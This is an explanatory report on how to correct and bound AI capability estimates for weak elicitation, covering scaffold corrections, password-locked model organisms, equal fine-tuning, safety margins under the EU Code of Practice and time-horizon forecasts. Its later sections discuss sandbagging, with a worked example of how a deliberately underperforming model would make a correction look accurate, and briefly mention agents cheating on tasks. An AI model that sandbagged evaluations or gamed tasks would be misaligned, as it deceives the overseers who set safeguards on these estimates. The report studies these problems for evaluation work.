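The predictions put nine of the ten pairs of models in the right order, but so do the uncorrected ReAct scores. A test of rankings therefore can't show whether this correction helps. The high AUC that Ge and colleagues reported for unseen model-scaffold pairs has the same weakness.

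With the correction, the average error is 7.9 points, compared with 10.0 if the evaluator assumes that the scaffold changes nothing. The correction therefore removes only about a fifth of the error, and using log-odds instead of points lowers it only slightly more, to 7.7. The correction works better for planner-actor-rater, where it reduces the average error from 8.8 points to 4.8. An evaluator who publishes a correction should report the average error with and without it, so that readers can judge how much it helps.

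The evaluator should hide the kind of result that the correction will have to predict. The test above hid one score at a time and kept the other models' results under the same scaffold. If nobody has run the new scaffold, the evaluator should instead hide every result from one scaffold, which is usually a harder test. Even then, the measured combinations of model and scaffold may not resemble the missing ones. Teams tend to publish the combinations that worked, so the correction could look more accurate on the hidden scores than it would be on the missing ones. Running a few randomly chosen missing combinations would avoid this problem.

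The same test works for inference budgets, using a single set of long runs. Suppose 500 runs have a success rate of 34% at 100,000 tokens and 40% at one million. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same gain, the rate at ten million will be 46%, with 30 new successes; if the gain halves each time, the rate will be 43%, with 15 new successes. The evaluator can hide the ten-million-token result and then check which prediction is closer. If it is the first, that supports assuming equal gains up to ten million tokens, but the curve could still flatten before 100 million.

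Evaluators can also record a prediction and test it when someone builds a better scaffold. How much the later result shows depends on what they were estimating. Suppose an evaluator had estimated that no scaffold could take GPT-5.6 Sol above 20% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's 38.3% would have refuted that estimate, but a later score of 15% would not have confirmed it, because a still better scaffold might score higher. If the evaluator had instead estimated what an actor could achieve with the methods of the time, a high score from a newly invented method would not count against the estimate.

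### Developing on one set of tasks and scoring on another

These tests are misleading if the evaluator improved the stronger scaffold using the same tasks it is scored on, because the winner's curse tends to make that score too high.

The AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist whose steps include setting an appropriate baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis and running a pilot study. It also covers two problems that can arise when researchers divide tasks into a development set and a scoring set. The first is data leakage, where information about the scoring tasks influences development. The second is distribution shift, where the two sets differ, so an improvement on one may not carry over to the other.

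The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three separate sets of tasks. Evaluators try out ideas by hand on two to five tasks, tune prompts and settings on about 70% to 80% of the rest, and keep the other 20% to 30% for the final score. They should not look at the final set during tuning. The guide covers automated tests of language models and not agent evaluations, although it says many of its practices apply to those too.

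On a small benchmark, this division leaves few tasks for the score. If 25 of 100 tasks are used for evaluation, a score near 50% has a standard error of ten points, which is too large to check most scaffold corrections. According to the guide, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. On a 500-task benchmark, an evaluator could tune on 50 tasks and score on the other 450, which would reduce the standard error to 2.4 points.

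Splitting a benchmark at random can also leak information between the two sets. If the benchmark contains several bugs from each software project, the same project may appear in both sets, and a prompt that explains the project's layout will help with both. Assigning each project entirely to one set tests whether the scaffold works on new projects, which is the better test unless the goal is to measure performance on those same projects.

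The Institute's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. If teams instead publish only the prompts and scaffolds that raised scores, the average published gain will be too large, and so will any correction based on it.

### Models with a known hidden capability

Hidden scores only show what a model did under another scaffold, so they can't establish whether it was capable of more. To study that, researchers build test models, often called model organisms, that have a capability they don't normally display.

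Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password. One way to express the result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

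If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 42% after elicitation, the recovery rate is 80%.

The main experiments tested models with about seven billion parameters on programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers used 30% of the problems for elicitation and a separate 20% to measure the results.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on the tasks with long answers, while MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. The final scores were close to the password score on every task except explaining mistakes, where a large gap remained. Greenblatt and colleagues think the gap arose because the reference explanations they used as demonstrations were worse than the ones the model could write with the password. When the demonstrations came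 from the strong model whose behaviour the password unlocked, recovery was nearly complete on all four tasks.

Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance on others, although the results varied on MMLU. Fine-tuning on a kind of problem that the locking had not covered was not very effective.

Poor demonstrations gave worse results, no matter how many there were. Models fine-tuned on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their own scores with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude and then tested it for dangerous capabilities.

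Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones, recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes, but did much worse on mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, so it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

These results are more informative about fine-tuning than about prompting, because the researchers made no special effort to build models that resist clever prompts. Hidden capabilities may also be harder to recover if they arise naturally. In a small experiment with simple functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the amount was still small.

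*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that success on a test model whose hidden capability is easy to elicit shows only that the test model was weak. It reports earlier findings that prompting and further training easily elicited the hidden capabilities of password-locked models. Researchers also need to confirm that the test model still has the capability, since they might otherwise blame the elicitation method for failing to recover something the model had lost.

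Password-locked models remain in use. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that writing the start of a locked model's answer for it partially recovers the hidden capability. The paper uses this partial recovery as a signal because a real evaluator would not know the password.

Recovery rates are better suited to comparing elicitation methods than to correcting a new model's score. A new model may have no hidden capability, and in the password experiments, recovery depended heavily on the task and the demonstrations. The corrected score also changes considerably with the assumed rate. Suppose fine-tuning raises a new model's score from 10% to 42%. The model's full score is 50% if fine-tuning recovers 80% of hidden capability, but 63% if it recovers 60%.

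### Giving every model the same training

Models can also differ in how well their developers prepared them for a type of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with 56 base models, which have not had the further training that produces a chat assistant. They compared models trained before and after November 2023 by fitting

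A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, α is how quickly they rise after that, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at the same training computation.

The newer models' advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each type of task, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the extra training, which suggests that newer ones had already seen a lot of similar material.

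Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave this correction an unusually good test by creating a gap of known size for it to remove. They took only older models and fine-tuned copies of them on the task data, which put the copies ahead by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. They then gave the originals and the copies the same further fine-tuning, and the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark. The method can clearly remove an advantage that comes from this kind of preparation. The experiment doesn't test whether it removes other advantages, because the researchers created the gap with the same data they used to remove it.

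After equal training, scores still rose with training computation, and the fitted curve matched them more closely than before, so the training hadn't simply made all the models alike. The format of the questions also seems to matter, since newer models had no clear advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

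Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well two benchmarks agree. Tau is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after equal training, so the share of pairs ranked in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

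The rankings could agree more after fine-tuning and still be wrong, because fine-tuning might have imposed its own order. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so most of the order existed before fine-tuning. For models with assistant training, the average tau was only 0.51. The choice of benchmarks may also favour the method, because Zhang and colleagues excluded six on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

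The choice of training data can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. An evaluator who picks one dataset therefore replaces an assumption about scaffolds with one about training data.

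Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model first practises on that example to learn the format. It then answers the benchmark's questions many times, and training reinforces whichever answer it gives most often. Changing the example changed the results by less than 1%. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions, their scores on the other half were almost the same, so the method doesn't seem to work by fitting the specific questions used in training.

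Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original model. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared. The earlier scores came from the teams' own papers, so differences in testing may explain part of the original gap. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead, which suggests that some training adds skills that a little practice doesn't.

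Equal training mainly removes differences in how familiar models are with a task and its format. It estimates what a model could do for someone able to fine-tune it, which may be much more than an ordinary user would get. It doesn't measure the effect of scaffolds, tools or larger inference budgets. The main studies used question-answering and mathematics tests rather than long agent tasks. The same training may also suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters. They also note that many benchmarks lack training data and that some companies don't easily allow fine-tuning.

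### When fine-tuning bounds capability

Safety assessments often need an upper bound on what a model will do, and fine-tuning provides one only under certain conditions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between bounding what people could get out of a model and bounding what the model might do by itself once deployed.

To estimate an upper limit on what people could do with a model, the evaluator needs a test team at least as capable as those people. A hundred full-time contractors could reasonably stand in for lone attackers, but no team could stand in for everyone who might improve a publicly released model over several years. Redwood Research therefore suggests assessing a fixed situation and repeating the assessment as scaffolds and training methods improve.

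Limiting what the model might do by itself is harder, because it may perform worse in the evaluation than it would in use. For fine-tuning to solve this, three things must be true:

- The model underperforms on the training tasks if it underperforms on the test tasks.
- The training signal gives underperformance a worse result than full effort.
- Training then removes the underperformance, and the improvement carries over to the test tasks.

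The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. If an evaluator divides ten dangerous tasks equally between training and testing, and the model underperforms on only one task, which is in the test set, training cannot correct it. The condition can also fail if the training and test tasks differ in ways the model can recognise.

The second condition depends on the quality of the demonstrations or the marking. Human demonstrations can hold a model back if the model works best in an unusual way. Redwood Research gives the example of a research-engineering benchmark on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. If people can't tell excellent work from good work when marking, training won't favour the excellent work.

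Even with a good signal, training may not be enough. The evaluator may have only a few demonstrations, or the model may never use the successful approach during reinforcement learning, much as the password-locked models rarely produced correct solutions in mathematics. People can sometimes help by suggesting approaches and checking that the model follows them.

Redwood Research regards experiments like those with password-locked models as the strongest evidence that elicitation works, but sees three limits. Developers built those models to underperform, and models that underperform for other reasons may respond differently to elicitation. A capable model might also underperform in the experiment itself. And the experiment can only measure recovery up to a level researchers have already seen, so it can't test for capabilities that nobody has elicited.

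### Deliberate underperformance

Every correction fitted to ordinary scores assumes that a score reflects what the model could do with the scaffold and budget it was given, so that results from other models show how much a better setup would add. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, violates this assumption because the score then depends partly on how much ability the model withheld.

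Suppose two models each score 30% under a simple scaffold. The first is performing as well as it can, while the second is underperforming on purpose and could score 80%. Adding a correction of 0.85 to the log-odds of each score gives an estimate of 50% for both. If the second model then scores 50% under a stronger scaffold because it is still underperforming, the correction will look perfect in a hidden-score test, even though the model could score 80%.

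Adding tasks would only narrow the interval around 50%, and partial pooling would pull the estimate towards results from models that were trying. Extrapolating to a larger budget would treat the deliberate failures as tasks the model had not yet solved. METR's failure review would also miss deliberate failures that looked like ordinary mistakes. The model's scores are still valid lower bounds, after allowing for sampling error.

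An evaluator using a correction therefore needs separate evidence that the model was trying. Fine-tuning can provide some of this evidence if Redwood Research's three conditions hold. Redwood Research also suggests checking whether the model can work out how to underperform, whether its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails on tasks that should be easy for it. The last two checks provide only weak evidence for a new kind of capability, because nobody knows what score to expect. Redwood Research wrote that it didn't think models at the time could do targeted sandbagging, but evaluators would have to establish this again for each more capable model.

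## What the assumptions do to thresholds, trends and forecasts

Developers and governments use capability estimates to decide when a model needs safeguards, to measure how fast AI is improving and to predict when future models will reach a given level. The same elicitation error can matter a lot for one of these uses and little for another. If every score is too low by the same amount, a dangerous model may pass a safety test, but the measured rate of progress may still be accurate.

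### Safety margins

A safety margin corrects for elicitation and other uncertainties, and the developer chooses it before making a decision. With a margin, the developer adds safeguards when a model's score comes close to the threshold.

Suppose a model needs safeguards if anyone could get it to score 50% on some benchmark. The table shows the measured score at which the developer should act, using the gains measured in earlier experiments as the margin.

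| Further gain that the margin allows for | Margin in log-odds | Score that triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| METR's 2024 improvements to GPT-4's scaffold | 0.36 | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a simple scaffold to the best public one | 1.21 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA, from ReAct to planner-actor-rater | 1.40 | 20% |

A model that scores 30% needs no safeguards under the first two margins but does under the other two.

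The margin has to cover later improvements to the model as well as mistakes in the original test. In its 2024 report, METR recommended allowing for improvements the developer might make before the next evaluation, and for improvements by malicious or reckless outsiders, especially if someone steals the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training). A developer that retests every six months needs to allow for six months of its own progress, but a thief can keep improving a stolen model for years, and the developer can't withdraw it.

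The margin also depends on how the developer assumes these sources of improvement combine. Suppose that fixing the original elicitation, later progress and a better-resourced user each add 0.3 in log-odds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the three gains are independent and normally distributed, a margin of 1.75 covers their total 95% of the time, and the developer should act at a score of 15%. Adding up a separate 95% limit for each gain gives a margin of 2.38, which lowers the trigger to 8.5%. That larger margin is right only if the three gains rise and fall together. The developer may also count one improvement twice, since a scaffold published after the test could be the one the better-resourced user would use.

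A developer whose margin is too small may release a dangerous model without safeguards. Too large a margin puts burdensome restrictions on harmless models, and may lower the trigger so far that nearly every model exceeds it. The right size depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should act whenever the chance that the model can reach the threshold is above 10%. When the possible gain has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this rule gives a margin of 1.14 and a trigger of 24%. A developer who allowed only for the average gain would wait until the model scored 38%.

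### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

The Code's provisions on margins apply to the most advanced models and appear in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the official text. Signatories have to define measurable levels of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must then apply a safety margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to take account of uncertainty about three things:

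- the sources of risk, such as capability improvements after the assessment
- the assessment itself, such as under-elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which someone might bypass or switch off.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no number or formula for it. Signatories must report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A developer could meet the second requirement by stating how large an elicitation gain would take the model over the threshold.

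The Code requires evaluators to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, match the elicitation abilities of the relevant malicious actors, and match the scaffolds and tools that the developer expects people to use. The target is therefore close to the score a specified actor could reach, rather than the highest score any elicitation could produce. Evaluators also need enough computation for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

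Elicitation also affects an exemption in the Code. A developer can skip some requirements, such as external evaluation, if a new model is no riskier than an earlier one already judged safe. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. Suppose the old model scores 40% and the new one 39% under a simple scaffold. If a better scaffold adds 0.4 in log-odds for the old model and 1.0 for the new one, their scores become 50% and 63%, and the new model no longer meets the condition. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, and that margin should allow for the possibility that better elicitation improves one model more than the other.

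Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's elicitation requirements with practices reported by eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its examples include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such practices reduce the gap that a margin has to cover, but they don't show how much of it remains.

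### Margins measured in training computation

A margin in percentage points on one benchmark is hard to apply to another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposed an early alternative, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to match the improvement from a better prompt, scaffold or other enhancement.

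If a scaffold adds 0.85 in log-odds on a benchmark where ten times more training computation adds 1.0, its compute-equivalent gain is about 7. Suppose a developer expects its models to cross a threshold after a tenfold increase in training computation. Finding this scaffold would take the models most of the way to the threshold without any new training.

The conversion depends heavily on how fast scores rise with training computation. If a tenfold increase in computation adds only 0.5 to the score, the same scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of about 50. An enhancement can therefore look very large simply because more training computation does little to raise scores on that benchmark.

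In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 by about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 improved METR's most advanced agent. However, METR had developed its techniques mainly for GPT-4, so better elicitation might have raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. In that case, METR overestimated the difference between the two models and would underestimate any elicitation gain measured relative to that difference.

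In a call for research proposals in early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy still listed measuring such gains as an open problem. It also asked which improvements should trigger a new evaluation of a model already in use, and how evaluators could tell when those improvements had been made.

### Time horizons and doubling times

Suppose METR's measured time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) doubles every 120 days, and better elicitation would always double it. The better-elicited horizon would also double every 120 days, but it would reach each level 120 days earlier. In general, if better elicitation multiplies the horizon by a constant m, the horizon reaches each level 120 × log₂(m) days earlier and its doubling time stays the same.

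The doubling time does change if the multiplier grows. Let T be the measured doubling time in days and r the factor by which the multiplier grows each year. The corrected doubling time T* satisfies

365/T* = 365/T + log₂(r).

With a measured doubling time of 120 days, the horizon doubles 3.04 times a year. If the multiplier rises 1.5-fold a year, that adds log₂(1.5), or 0.58, doublings a year, for a total of 3.63 and a corrected doubling time of about 101 days. If the multiplier shrinks by a factor of 1.5 each year, the corrected doubling time is about 149 days.

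The next table shows how these assumptions affect a forecast of when the horizon under better elicitation will reach 160 hours, or four working weeks. The measured horizon starts at 16 hours.

| Effect of better elicitation | Corrected doubling time | Days until 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 120 days | 399 |
| Doubles every horizon | 120 days | 279 |
| No effect today, then a multiplier that rises 1.5-fold a year | 101 days | 334 |
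| Doubles today's horizon, and the multiplier rises 1.5-fold a year | 101 days | 234 |

Over this period, doubling the horizon throughout changes the date more than applying a multiplier that starts at one and grows. The growing multiplier would matter more in a longer forecast.

An evaluator can estimate the horizon multiplier from a gain in log-odds. In METR's formula for success, adding d to the log-odds of every task multiplies the horizon by e^(d/β), where β is the slope of the curve. With a slope of 0.6, the 0.36 gain from METR's work on GPT-4's scaffold would multiply the horizon by 1.8, which equals about 104 days of progress at a 120-day doubling time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain of 1.21 would multiply it by 7.5, or nearly a year of progress. Both calculations assume that the gain is the same for short and long tasks and carries over to METR's tasks.

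The multiplier may grow or shrink over time. In the AI Security Institute's tests, newer models tended to gain more from large token budgets, so a fixed budget may underestimate newer models more than older ones. But if evaluators have become better at elicitation, some of the measured progress comes from their improvement, and the multiplier is shrinking. In comparisons with Claude Code and Codex, METR found no major gain from changing the scaffold, but these comparisons covered only a few models and can't show how the multiplier changes over time.

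A growing multiplier would also be difficult to detect. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, it would increase 2.25-fold in two years. That is much smaller than the eightfold range of the 95% interval for METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs from five to 40 hours.

METR's guidelines call for moderate elicitation effort, and after its 2024 experiments METR expected "substantial headroom to remain". So it seems reasonable to treat its measured horizons as lower bounds on what better elicitation could achieve, after allowing for sampling error. But they could still overstate how fast achievable horizons are growing, because measured horizons grow faster than achievable ones if the gap between them is shrinking.

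Choices in the analysis can matter as much as elicitation. METR's March 2026 correction lowered some recent time horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to up to about 39 days of progress at a 120-day doubling time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success instead of failure raised the estimate from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, a difference of at least 18 months of progress at that rate.

### Forecasts under weak and strong elicitation

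In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. Their *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* is the source of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores of 33% and 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The method predicts a benchmark score in two steps:

Elo = c × release date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × Elo + b))).

Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first formula only to frontier models, meaning those rated at least as high as every earlier model. They fitted the second to all their models, assuming that the same rating implies the same benchmark score whether or not a model is at the frontier. Together, the formulas imply that the log-odds of a frontier model's score rise linearly over time.

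They compared this method with five others on 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the next. The Elo-based method's typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A method that replaced Elo with a summary of scores on several benchmarks did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but Elo had the advantage of being available for almost all frontier models.

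This was a reasonable test of the general method, but not of its use to forecast agents' performance a year ahead. Some test periods were only two months long, and none of the six benchmarks involved scaffolds.

For the weak-elicitation forecast, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models under one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. Each run could use up to 50 messages and two million tokens. The scaffold deleted the oldest messages when the history got too long, much like the one that lowered scores on ARC-AGI-3. Its prompt for SWE-bench included some task-specific guidance, telling the model to find the bug, fix it, write a test and run the tests. For the strong-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards.

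| Forecast | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation, January 2026 | 54% | 55% |
| Strong elicitation, January 2026 | 87% | 66% |
| Weak elicitation reaches 90% | January 2028 | June 2027 |
| Strong elicitation reaches 90% | March 2026 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench, the choice of elicitation level moves the forecast date for reaching 90% by 22 months. That is almost as wide as the 95% interval for the strong-elicitation date, which runs from October 2025 to September 2027. On Cybench, the difference is only six months. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put far less effort into elicitation on Cybench. A small difference between forecasts therefore doesn't show that better elicitation would achieve little.

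The Cybench forecast also required a much larger extrapolation, because none of the models tested under the simple scaffold had scored above 20%. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks, Pimpale and colleagues found no strong-elicitation results to use. They predicted that models would match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

Models with similar Elo ratings can also differ in how well they perform as agents. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were rated 1284 and 1285, but scored 33% and 21% on SWE-bench Verified under the same scaffold. That difference is 0.64 in log-odds, about half of what Claude gained from the best public scaffold.

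The forecasts also depend on an assumption about how the elicitation gap changes. The weak-elicitation forecast for January 2026 is 54%. If strong elicitation raised that score by as much in log-odds as it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, the result would be 80%. Adding the same number of percentage points gives 83%, closing the same share of the distance to 100% gives 74%, and multiplying by the same ratio gives an impossible 102%. The separately fitted strong-elicitation forecast of 87% implies a gain of 1.74 in log-odds, compared with Claude's 1.21, so it depends on an implicit assumption that the gap would grow.

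### What happened on SWE-bench Verified

The strong-elicitation forecast appears to have been somewhat too high. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives the highest score published by April 2026 as 80.8%, Claude Opus 4.6's average over 25 trials. That is six points below the forecast for January. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because it left out recent gains from larger inference budgets.

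The 80.8% is very close to the 80% implied by a constant gain in log-odds, but that calculation starts from the weak-elicitation forecast, which may have been much too low. The forecast's trend line implies about 72% by October 2026. In a study Liu and Han published that month, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 81.8% on 445 SWE-bench tasks with the minimal mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Most of their comparisons between scaffolds on these tasks ruled out a gap of more than five points.

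This suggests that the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds on SWE-bench has shrunk since 2024, while the forecasts implied it would grow. The comparison is rough, because mini-SWE-agent isn't the scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used, and Liu and Han didn't run the full benchmark. Developers may also have trained newer models to do things that scaffolds once had to prompt them to do, such as writing tests and retrying.

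Flaws in the benchmark make the forecasts harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which can raise scores.

Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a model could eventually score 100%. If the 51 tasks that all of the top ten leaderboard entries failed are impossible to pass, the maximum is 89.8%, and no amount of elicitation could produce the 90% they forecast. A model that scored 80.8% would then have solved 90% of the tasks it could pass. The forecast's error may therefore come from the benchmark as much as from the assumptions about elicitation or progress.

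### Older models in published research

Published studies can also understate what AI can do because they test old or inexpensive models. Gringras and Salahshoor audited research on language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They used a language model to identify 18,574 relevant papers among 112,303 records and to extract details from those papers.

An audit compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time of each test. Where a paper tested several models, the audit used the strongest. It measured the difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. The median lag was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This is a revision of the 10.85 points reported in the audit's first version, published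 in May 2026.

This estimate depends on when the researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't report. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, unless the paper gave a test date or the model was released after that point.

| Assumption about the test date | Median lag in index points |
|---|---|
| At publication, unless the paper gives a date | 14.84 |
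| 180 days before publication, unless the paper gives a date | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication, unless the paper gives a date | 3.83 |
| Only papers that give a usable date | 3.52 |

The last row covers only 746 papers, which may differ from the others in more than their reporting. Still, it suggests that the typical lag could be much smaller than the main figure. The direction of the result is more certain, because the median was positive under every assumption tested.

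The lag combines the age of the tested model with the use of a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available. Neither part measures elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers where a stronger relative had come out within 90 days of the tested model and was available at the time of the test. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points, but for most of these papers the comparison was between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with release dates recorded as exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI gives a release date for GPT-4 that is one day earlier. Using that date puts those pairs outside the 90-day limit and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

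The index assigns each model a fixed score, regardless of the prompts and tools used in a study. The lag would therefore be zero for a study that tested the best available model with a poor prompt, and could still be large for one that elicited an old model expertly.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked what papers disclosed about elicitation. Among papers that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of the available full texts reported whether it was on. Only 1.2% of the full texts they could assess disclosed every relevant setting. Readers therefore usually can't tell how large a correction a result needs. Some authors may have used a strong set-up without describing it, so these figures don't show how often elicitation was weak. About half of the abstracts also drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested.

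One illustration of how weaknesses could add up starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine downgrades, ending at 9.9%. Each downgrade multiplies the score by a fixed ratio, which assumes that the effects are independent. Only three of the ratios come from direct measurements on the benchmark, and all three also involve a change of model. The other six are estimates based on related experiments. Several modest losses can combine into a large one (nine losses of 10% leave 39% of the original score), but the calculation can't be used to correct any particular paper's results.

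The audit also found that the lag grows by about four index points a year. A trend based on the models tested in published papers would therefore rise about four points a year more slowly than the frontier, even with perfect elicitation.
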